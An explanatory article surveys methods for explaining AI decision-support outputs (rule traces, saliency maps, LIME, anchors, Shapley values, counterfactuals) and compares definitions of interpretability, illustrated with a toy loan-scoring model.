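# What explanations of AI decision support should provide, and what interpretability means

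## What counts as an explanation of an AI recommendation?

Decision support is the use of an AI system to inform a decision that a person or an organisation makes. A bank may use such a system to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, a hospital to suggest a diagnosis, and an analyst to summarise evidence. An explanation here is information about why the system produced a particular output. People disagree about what it should contain, partly because they want it for different reasons. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the system's advice. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan and what they can do about it. An auditor, such as a regulator or a court's expert, wants to know whether the system works as it should.

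A loan application passes through three stages that are easy to confuse. A model computes a score, the bank compares the score with a threshold to produce a recommendation, and a loan officer decides. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish the score from the decision. Refusing credit is not the same as predicting default, since a lender may accept a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. The officer may also overrule the recommendation, or may have read a letter from an employer that never went into the model.

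A toy lender makes the differences easier to see. Its model uses two inputs: $I$ is 1 if the applicant has proven income and 0 if not, and $R$ is 1 if the applicant has a clean credit record and 0 if not. The score is

$$0.2 + 0.2I + 0.1R + 0.3IR$$

and the system recommends approval at 0.6 or above. The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.3 only when the applicant has both.

| Proven income | Clean record | Score | Recommendation |
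|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Approve |

The applicant in the second row has income but no clean record and scores 0.4. The formula is so short that the bank could explain this score by showing the arithmetic. Most of the methods below exist because that is not possible with real models.

### Rule traces, and why neural networks ended them

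The oldest kind of explanation is a printout of the system's own steps. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored knowledge as if-then rules that specialists supplied. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues print one of its rules in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", weighted 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

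Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY. In the sample consultation that Scott and colleagues give, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY displays the rule in use, the three facts about the organism that the program already has, and the one it still lacks. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule assigns the organism to a particular family of bacteria, with weight 0.8. A second WHY displays the rule one level higher, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, tracing back to how the program established a fact. When the physician asks how it established the gram stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question. Both commands relied on a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and why any rule had failed.

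The feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the 1984 book on the project, the first version displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English translation would partly justify the question to a doctor. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for such a program.

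A trace shows exactly which rules the system used, but it can leave out why those rules are true. MYCIN held no "support knowledge", the medical reasons behind a rule, so a student who wanted to know why round gram-negative organisms suggest Neisseria could only look at the rule itself. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) notes that early traces also left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them.

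Neural networks have no such rules to print. A network multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers that training has adjusted to fit past examples), adds up the results, and passes them through further layers of the same kind. An engineer can record every step, but no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "the record is not clean". The small network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to predict law students' grades from three inputs had 941 weights, which is tiny by modern standards. Harborne, Willis and colleagues write in *Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion* that traces made of network weights "are not explicable".

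Researchers therefore turned to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines the model after training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts this with transparency, which means understanding how the model itself works. The meaning of "interpretability" is disputed, and post-hoc explanation and transparency are rival senses of the word.

### Maps, past cases and local surrogates

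A saliency map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Harborne and colleagues made these maps for a network that classifies London traffic-camera images as congested or not, using red for regions that supported "congested" and green for regions that counted against it. They then ran a car detector over the highlighted regions. The resulting list of objects can be shared with someone who isn't allowed to see the image.

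Their system also explains by example. For an image with a congestion probability of 0.7, for instance, it shows one training image that the network rates near 0.6 and another near 0.8. These images have similar ratings but may not look alike. Older case-based reasoning systems instead retrieved labelled cases that resembled the new one. In the bank, an officer might see a few earlier applicants with proven income and a blemished record, and the outcomes of their loans.

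The traffic maps came from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It first describes the case in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains or which patches make up an image. It removes some of these at random, many times over, and runs each altered version through the original model. Versions close to the original case get more weight. Finally it fits a linear model with only a few terms to the results. In symbols, the explanation of case $x$ is

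$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The weighting $\pi_x$ favours versions close to $x$, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn (2019) stress that LIME is only one method of this type, and that a designer can replace each component.

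Suppose we fit a linear surrogate to the loan applicant's row and the two neighbouring rows of the table, which each differ from it in a single input. The surrogate, $0.2 + 0.2I + 0.4R$, reproduces all three scores exactly. For the remaining row, someone with a clean record and no income, it gives 0.6, enough for approval, while the real model gives 0.3. The surrogate is correct for the rows it was fitted to, but its formula doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

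Two years later, the same three researchers took up this problem in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). Here the explanation is an if-then rule that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. An anchor's precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision, 95% in their experiments. On data from the lending website Lending Club, a FICO score (a US credit score) of 649 or less was enough by itself to anchor the prediction "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the loan amount mattered too. For the toy lender's refused applicant, *no clean record, therefore refuse* is a perfect anchor. It holds with or without income and covers every applicant whose record is not clean.

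### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, and its most prominent version borrows from game theory. Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on them, in which the inputs are the players and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The idea is to add the inputs one at a time, note how much the score moves at each step, and average over every order in which one could add them:

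$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of input $i$, and $F$ is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every set $S$ of inputs without $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$. $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's own values and the rest have baseline values, so the square bracket is the change in score from adding $i$ to $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial ($3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$). The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

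The baseline is an applicant with neither income nor a clean record, who scores 0.2. We can add the actual applicant's income and record in either order. If we add income first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and adding the record changes nothing, because the applicant's record is no cleaner than the baseline's. If we add the record first, the score stays at 0.2, and adding income then raises it to 0.4. In both orders, income contributes 0.2 and the record contributes 0. These are the Shapley values, which must add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the applicant's, here 0.2.

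Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus the baseline sum to the model's output. A missing input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number does not fall. The number of sets $S$ doubles with each further input, so 30 inputs give about a billion combinations to evaluate. Practical software therefore relies on sampling and other shortcuts, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys. SHAP's standard baseline is the model's average prediction, whereas the toy example uses a single comparison applicant.

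A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement, they leave the model alone and search over inputs, looking for an altered case $x'$ that makes

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

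as small as possible. The first part is the distance between the new score and the wanted score $y'$; the second is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The search raises $\lambda$ until the score comes close enough to the target. For $d$ they propose adding up the changes to each input, with each change divided by how much that input typically varies, which favours answers that alter only a few things. The altered case also has to be possible. With a cruder distance and no constraints, their search on the law-school data returned values such as 0.3 for race, which the data codes as either 0 or 1.

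For the toy applicant the counterfactual is immediate. With a clean record the score would be 0.8, and the system would recommend approval.

So the record has a Shapley value of zero, even though it is the only thing keeping the applicant from getting the loan. The Shapley values account for how this applicant's score rose from the baseline's 0.2 to 0.4, and the record did not contribute to that rise. The counterfactual describes what would have to differ for the recommendation to change. If the baseline is instead an approved applicant, who has both the income and the record and scores 0.8, the Shapley values become 0 for income and −0.4 for the record. The applicant and the model are the same in both cases, so an attribution is almost impossible to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

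A different baseline will not always remove the conflict. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case with three inputs, which can be added in six orders. The third input raises the outcome in two orders, lowers it in two and has no effect in two. These effects cancel, so its Shapley value is zero, yet changing that input alone reverses the decision. They also used Lending Club data on 71,938 loans to simulate a lender that refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and income to vary, and computed Shapley values for the decision itself instead of the estimated chance of default. Each input got 0.5, and changing either one to the average would have brought approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both inputs. The Shapley values were still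 0.5 and 0.5, so an applicant planning to reapply could not use them to work out whether changing one input would be enough.

Counterfactual explanations also depend on what the applicant is compared with. In the same simulation, one applicant's loan was about 16,000 dollars above the average, and "the loan amount is too large" was a valid explanation of the refusal. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead compared the applicant with similar people whom the system would have approved, the amount was ordinary, and the only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was about 32,600 dollars lower than expected.

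### Local or global, faithful or plausible

Nearly all the explanations so far have been local, meaning that each concerns one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. The toy lender's table is a global explanation, and so is the observation that proven income adds 0.2 to an applicant's score without a clean record and 0.5 with one. The refused applicant's local explanation contains only the 0.2 figure. Global explanations matter most to whoever is responsible for the whole system, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that banking regulators often require credit-scoring models that people can understand as a whole. Generalising from local explanations is risky because an input that decides one case may hardly matter in the next. The LIME paper suggests showing the user a small selection of explained cases, chosen to be representative of the model.

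The other distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to the reader. If the toy lender's officer told the applicant that the loan was too large, the applicant might well accept it, because banks do refuse loans for that reason. But the explanation would be false, because the model has no input for loan size. Lipton raised this problem when he asked how anyone could show an explanation to be "correct and not merely appeasing".

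An explanation can describe a model accurately but make no sense as an account of the subject, and this can be useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2016 paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The explanation was absurd as a guide to telling the two subjects apart, but it revealed a defect in the model that a more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden.

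Faithfulness comes in degrees, because a simplified account of a complicated model always leaves something out. Researchers use both theorems and experiments to determine how much the common methods leave out. Faithfulness is also always relative to what is being explained. The Shapley values of 0.2 and 0 are faithful to the toy model's score, but they do not show that the threshold was 0.6. If the loan officer refused because of a telephone call to the applicant's employer, the values do not explain the refusal at all.

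## What do researchers mean by interpretability?

Researchers do not agree on what interpretability is. Some apply the word to models, some to explanations, and some to what a person gains from either, so they can disagree about whether the same system is interpretable or opaque. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found a similar spread when they interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language software, ten in companies and five at universities. Seven said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten, including at least two of those seven, tied interpretability to understanding the model's internals, regardless of any particular output, and ten tied explainability to particular outputs. The sample is small and came partly through the interviewers' own contacts, so the numbers are a poor guide to how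 common each usage is elsewhere.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three positions in the literature: that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, that an explainable model is interpretable by default, and that the two words mean the same thing.

### Following the model's own calculations

Most of the interviewees used "interpretability" to mean something close to what Lipton calls transparency. This transparency comes in three kinds, which concern the whole model, its parts and its training.

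A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thinks human capacity is so limited that the room for disagreement is only a few orders of magnitude. By this definition, a model's size matters more than its type. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The size of a tree can be measured by the whole tree or by the path that leads to one prediction. Each case follows only one path, so a person may be able to work out a single prediction from a tree far too large to take in as a whole.

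*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, which any doctor understands. An input built by combining a dozen others fails this test, even if the model is otherwise simple. Lipton also warns that weights can look more intuitive than they are. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

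*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, researchers can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep networks offered no such guarantee. One person whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed described interpretability as understanding "how model's weights are updated", which also seems to refer to training.

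Humans have none of these three properties. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal but cannot list the steps their brain went through. Lipton concludes that if people are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense, and that post-hoc interpretability can still be useful. For example, a diagnostic model that points to similar past patients may inform a doctor without revealing anything about how it works. Lipton asks researchers to state which sense they mean. They can show that a model is transparent by examining the model itself, but for a post-hoc explanation they have to name an objective and show that the explanation meets it.

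### Testing what a person can do

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapted a dictionary definition and called a system interpretable if someone can explain it or present it "in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both transparent models and post-hoc explanations. It does not specify what counts as understandable, which they propose to determine by experiment.

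They also think people need explanations only when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A bank may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything it means by fairness, so it cannot simply train the model to be fair and measure the result. Uncertainty alone does not make an explanation necessary. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several readings may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain. A machine that sorts letters by postal code also needs no explanation, because long use has shown that it works.

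Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real users and the real task, or a shortened version of it. Loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanations, and researchers would compare their errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In *forward simulation* they see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation* they also see the output, and have to say what change to the input would produce a different one.
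- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. This makes sense mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy, and which proxies suit which applications was an open question when they wrote.

In forward simulation, the participant has to predict what the model will do, even where the model is wrong. If the toy lender's system refuses an applicant with a clean record and no proven income, "refuse" is the correct answer, even if that applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

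Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, measure success against the task instead. They start from a *target model* $M_T$, which stands for whoever receives the information and can be a person or a simple program. A procedure passes on some information, and the target becomes $M_T'$. The procedure is *δ-interpretable* if

$$e_{M_T'} \le \delta \cdot e_{M_T}$$

where $e$ is the expected error on the task, over whatever range of cases matters. Suppose a loan officer misjudges 20 of every 100 applications alone, and 12 of every 100 with the help of explanations. Since 12 is 0.6 times 20, the explanations are 0.6-interpretable for that officer. Values nearer zero are better. If the officer gets worse, δ rises above 1, and Dhurandhar and colleagues compare this to a teacher who is "interpretable but bad". In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017),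 the same condition appears in terms of information that the procedure "communicates" to the target.

One restriction is that the target must stay the same type of model. A linear target can receive new weights, but it cannot gain an interaction like the one in the toy lender's formula. Without this restriction, a procedure could score well by replacing a simple target with the complicated model itself.

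The motivating example in *TIP* is a neural network that detected malicious software very well. It relied mainly on the comments that programmers leave in their code, which malware writers tend to omit or write badly. A person can use that rule without following the network's calculations. In one of the paper's own experiments, a random forest (a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees) predicted how pleasant people find different smells. Dhurandhar and colleagues used its predictions to train a small linear model that was nearly as accurate. The linear model's five most important inputs led experts to plan new laboratory work. Another experiment, on images of handwritten digits, showed that the most complex model is not always the best one for training a simple model.

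The formula contains no term for faithfulness. Dhurandhar and colleagues even allow the procedure to be an oracle that supplies useful information with no complex model behind it. So δ measures how much the information helps with the task, whether or not it describes the model accurately.

### Predicting every output

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, go back to predicting the model and turn it into an exact condition. Write $m$ for the model, $h$ for the user's own reasoning, and $\tau$ for a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for that user if, for every input $x$,

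$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

Barbiero and colleagues use the term *inference equivariance* for the condition that two routes to an answer agree. In one route, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the other, someone translates the input into the user's terms first and the user works out the answer. This is in effect forward simulation over every possible input.

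An officer who believes that the toy lender approves anyone with a clean record predicts the system correctly on three of the four rows, but wrongly on the applicant who has a clean record and no income. Barbiero and colleagues would call the system partially interpretable for this officer, because they treat interpretability as a matter of degree and as relative to the user. They note that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a user with suitable reasoning.

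Checking the condition is the hard part. The toy lender has four possible combinations of inputs, but each additional yes-or-no input doubles that number. A picture of only 100 black-or-white pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions, and testing some of them proves nothing about the rest.

Barbiero and colleagues prove that a complete check can be shorter than the full table only if the model compresses its inputs into fewer variables without losing anything relevant to the task, and the translation preserves meaning, so that the user's word and the model's variable refer to the same objects. They therefore recommend models that first work out a few *concepts* a person has words for and then decide from those concepts alone. The deciding step should consist of small parts with few inputs each. A lender's network might read months of bank statements, reduce them to "steady income" and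 "missed payments", and base its recommendation only on these two. An officer could check the deciding step against a table of four rows, and could correct a wrong value for "missed payments" and rerun that step.

The approach makes the model less accurate if the concepts leave out something relevant. A user can also predict every output and still misunderstand the model. In one of the paper's examples, the model's concepts for zero and one have swapped meanings, but both routes still arrive at the same answer because the translation swaps them consistently.

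An overlapping team has since tightened the definition. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)" and add three conditions. The model must discard irrelevant detail in its inputs, use concepts in the same sense as the user, and have a form the user can reason about. Whether a model meets the last condition depends largely on the user. Someone who can only think in terms of weights and sums cannot follow a model that responds when exactly one of two conditions holds, while a researcher with more mathematics can. The 2026 paper also rules out feature attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME, because they work on the original inputs and so leave the model as hard to check as before.

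### Separate words for the system and the person

Part of the confusion arises because one word covers both what a system provides and what someone understands. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) separates the two with five terms. An *explanation* is information a system provides about the cause of an output and the reason for it, and an *interpretation* is the understanding someone forms from that explanation. *Explainability* is how far a system can clarify what caused its outputs. *Transparency* is how far it provides information about its training data and its internal workings or structure. *Interpretability* is how far someone gains and can use the information that explanations and transparency provide.

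Interpretability in this sense depends on both the person and the system, so Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles that people can have towards a system. Their definition of transparency also differs from Lipton's because it depends on disclosure. A five-line formula that a bank keeps secret is simulatable in Lipton's sense but has almost no transparency in theirs. A bank that publishes all the weights of a neural network becomes more transparent, but doing so doesn't explain why it refused any particular applicant.

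Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) divides the subject further, into seven definitions. The first two are general, and the other five apply them to parts of an AI system.

| Term | Definition | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How far an observer can reach a meaningful understanding of an event, representation, model or account | Anyone making sense of any part of the system |
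| Explainability | The capacity to construct and communicate an account that should make an event or outcome understandable, including causes where the evidence warrants them | Anyone telling somebody else about it |
| Interpretability of data | How far an observer can give meaning to the inputs, their measurement and their limits | Knowing what "clean record" covers |
| Interpretability of a model | How far an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question | Reading the scoring formula |
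| Explainability of a result | The capacity to give an account of one output for a particular question and audience | Being able to write a letter that answers "why was I refused?" |
| Post-hoc interpretability | The capacity to find out about a trained model with an additional method | Computing Shapley values |
| Interpretability of an explanation | How far the recipient can understand the account in its context | The applicant understanding the letter |

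Zhong describes these as working definitions relative to an observer and offers no scale for measuring them. None of them guarantees that an account is faithful. They are useful for locating a failure. For example, an applicant who cannot understand an accurate letter has a different problem from one whose bank does not know why its model rejected the application.

Software engineers have also asked how much an explanation must achieve to count as one. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four published definitions. In three of them, information is an explanation only if it makes the matter understandable or interpretable, while the fourth requires only that it contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues adopt the weaker wording because explaining usually takes several exchanges. They also distinguish interpretability, a system's ability to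 provide meaning in understandable terms, from explainability, its ability to provide information that helps a human understand it. It is hard to think of a system that would have one and lack the other. ISO (2025) has published a technical specification on explainability and interpretability in AI systems.

### Mechanistic interpretability

In current research on language models, "interpretability" often has the narrower meaning of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two criteria for it. The analysis must examine the network's internals, such as individual neurons or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. Researchers may switch a component off (*ablation*), replace its activity with activity from another input (*patching*), or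 push the activity in a chosen direction (*steering*).

The second criterion is more demanding. Suppose researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from a lending network's internal activity whether the applicant has missed payments. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To show that the network uses it, the researchers have to alter that activity and see the recommendation change. SHAP and LIME fall outside the definition because, as Barez and colleagues write, they identify which inputs matter "but not the computations linking inputs to outputs".

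Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give four conditions instead, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. An explanation must concern the network itself and not the system around it, refer to real entities within the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that a test could refute. Neither paper includes the loan officer or the applicant in its criteria. A mechanistic explanation can succeed even if only a few specialists can follow it, which is almost the reverse of what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant.

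Researchers haven't settled on a definition of interpretability either. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Barez and colleagues point out that papers under the same label support very different conclusions, since intervening to change a behaviour is much easier than identifying the mechanism that produces it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

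### Four systems compared

The definitions give different answers about the same system. Imagine that a bank is considering four:

- a scorecard of five yes-or-no questions, each worth some points, with approval above a certain total
- a linear model with 500 inputs from the applicant's financial history
- a random forest of 500 decision trees, with SHAP values for each decision
- a language model that reads the application and writes a recommendation with its reasons

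Few of the researchers above have judged these exact cases, so most of the verdicts in the table are inferences from the wording of their definitions. Where a definition depends on the user, the user is a loan officer.

| Definition | Scorecard | Linear model, 500 inputs | Random forest with SHAP | Language model with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | No | No |
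| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Yes, if every input has a plain meaning | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Depends on how the bank set the points | Yes | Partly | No |
| Lipton: post-hoc explanation | Unnecessary | None supplied | Yes | Yes |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable to a human | Almost certainly | Needs a test | Needs a test | Yes on the wording, but needs a test |
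| Dhurandhar and colleagues: lower error | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test |
| Tomsett and colleagues: usable information gained | High | Low | Some | Some, if the reasons are accurate |
| Barbiero and colleagues, 2025: predictable outputs | Fully | In part | In part | In part |
| Barbiero and colleagues, 2026: four conditions | Yes | Unlikely | No | No |
| Zhong: interpretability of the model | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
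| Zhong: interpretability of the explanation | High | None supplied | Depends on training | High |
| Dhaini and colleagues' majority: model's internals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Barez and colleagues: mechanistic | Not a neural network | Not a neural network | No | No |

The scorecard does well on almost every test. An officer can add up the points in seconds, and the 32 possible combinations of answers fit on one page. The exception is the error test of Dhurandhar and colleagues. An officer who already knows the scorecard by heart makes as many mistakes after seeing it again as before, so δ is 1.

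The linear model meets some of Lipton's criteria but not others. It fails simulatability, because working out one score by hand would take more than 40 minutes at five seconds per multiplication. But each weight has a meaning if its input does, and the training is well understood. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model. That claim is fair for a specialist who can examine the weights with a computer, but this kind of interpretability would not help a loan officer with a customer at the desk. Lipton adds that linear models often need elaborately constructed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, and then they lose decomposability as well.

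A single prediction from the forest may take 5,000 comparisons, if each tree involves ten questions. Each question is readable by itself, so the forest technically meets the decomposability criterion, which suggests that the criterion is too weak for large models. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different forests. The SHAP values make the forest interpretable in the post-hoc sense but do little to help anyone predict its next output. Similarly, nobody could work out another applicant's score from the toy lender's Shapley values. One variant, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of the trees, but Zhong still classes its results as an additional analysis. Dhurandhar and colleagues, however, consider that a forest can be an excellent source of interpretable information, as the one that predicted smells was.

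The disagreement is sharpest over the language model. Its internals are by far the least accessible of the four, but its explanations are the most readable. It might beat the scorecard if "understandable terms" were all that mattered. Mechanistic researchers can study the network that produced the text, but the written reasons are just more output. Zhong warns that fluent wording does not show that an explanation is faithful, and would record a rationale nobody can trace to evidence as an unresolved gap in the explanation. Lipton described an early case of the same problem, in which one model learned to play a game and a second learned to put the first model's strategy into words. The second model was trained to match explanations that human players had given, so it could produce plausible accounts of the play that did not describe how the first model chose its moves.

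## Is interpretability one property, and is it worth pursuing?

The same language model can be the least interpretable system in a comparison or one of the most, depending on the definition. Lipton thinks researchers need more than the right definition, because people who ask for interpretability want several different things, and using one word for all of them obscures the differences.

### Several aims under one word

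The standard measures of a model use only its predictions and the correct answers. Anyone who wants an interpretation must care about something these measures miss. Lipton finds five such aims in the literature: to trust the model, to learn about causes, to know whether the model will keep working in new circumstances, to give decision-makers more information, and to check that the model is fair.

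Even trust has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it, and an interpretation adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that fails only where people also fail is safe to run unsupervised, but one that fails on cases people find easy may need supervision even if it is more accurate overall.

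The aims can also conflict. An explanation designed to win trust can hide unfairness. For example, employers and colleges can disguise racial or gender discrimination by crediting their decisions to "leadership" or "originality". Telling borrowers how a credit score works helps them, but it can make the score less reliable. They can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. Insisting on models that doctors can understand may win their trust now but prevent better care later. These conflicts are one reason Lipton asks researchers to say which sense of interpretability they mean.

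Interpretability need not be a single property just because its aims have a common source. Lipton observes that they all arise where the goal a model was trained for differs from what people care about in practice, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. A bank that wonders whether its model will still work in a recession and an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal both face this mismatch, but they need different information. Accordingly, Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which part does the explaining.

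### Solving the underlying problems directly

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. People often want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. They could pursue those goals directly, and the focus on opacity amounts to "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". For example, a bank could measure how many approved loans go unpaid, compare error rates between men and women, and replace its model if the results are bad, all without understanding how the model works.

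Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, repeats her comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculations might include no justification for refusing the loan. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and contestability depend more on understanding why a decision is correct than on transparency. A refused applicant might, for example, need evidence that similar loans usually go unpaid.

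Being able to read a model also does not ensure that the model is good. Interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee" (*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2023).

Tests are limited because people test for what they have thought of, and Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. In a well-known case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive.

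An ordinary accuracy test on records from the same hospital would have confirmed the asthma pattern. According to the magazine Nautilus, the researchers noticed it because a readable rule-based system had learned it, and they were certain that their neural networks had too. Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested for it, but the researchers came to suspect it by reading the rule.

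Krishnan's proposal therefore works best for goals that people can specify and measure in advance. It also doesn't suit cases where people want the reasons themselves. If applicants have a right to know why a model judged them uncreditworthy, a good test result for the model as a whole doesn't satisfy that right. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

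### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Others keep the concept but deny that a model can be interpretable by itself. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025), Zhou and Danks hold that a model is interpretable for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people it affects, and that researchers should measure interpretability against that audience's goals. They admit that there are no clear criteria for doing so. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez thinks researchers must first say what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision, because otherwise the people designing explanations have no definite goal.

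The machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy wrote in 2023 that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues quote this and then offer their own definition, which tests whether a user can predict every output. Their equation is the same for everybody, but its result depends on the user, so it is compatible with Murphy's claim if "universal" means giving the same result for every audience. The equation doesn't account for the user's purpose, however. An applicant who can predict that the bank will refuse them again satisfies it, but may still have no idea how to challenge the refusal.

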